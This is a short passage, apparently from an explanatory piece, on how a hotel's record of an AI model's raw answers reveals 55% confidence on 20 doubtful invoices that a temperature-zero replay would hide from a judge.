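or about 1 in 156,000. A judge who saw the temperature-zero run replayed perfectly might well conclude that the model was sure of all 41. The raw-answers field in the hotel's record would correct that impression, because it shows the 55% beside each of the 20 doubtful invoices.
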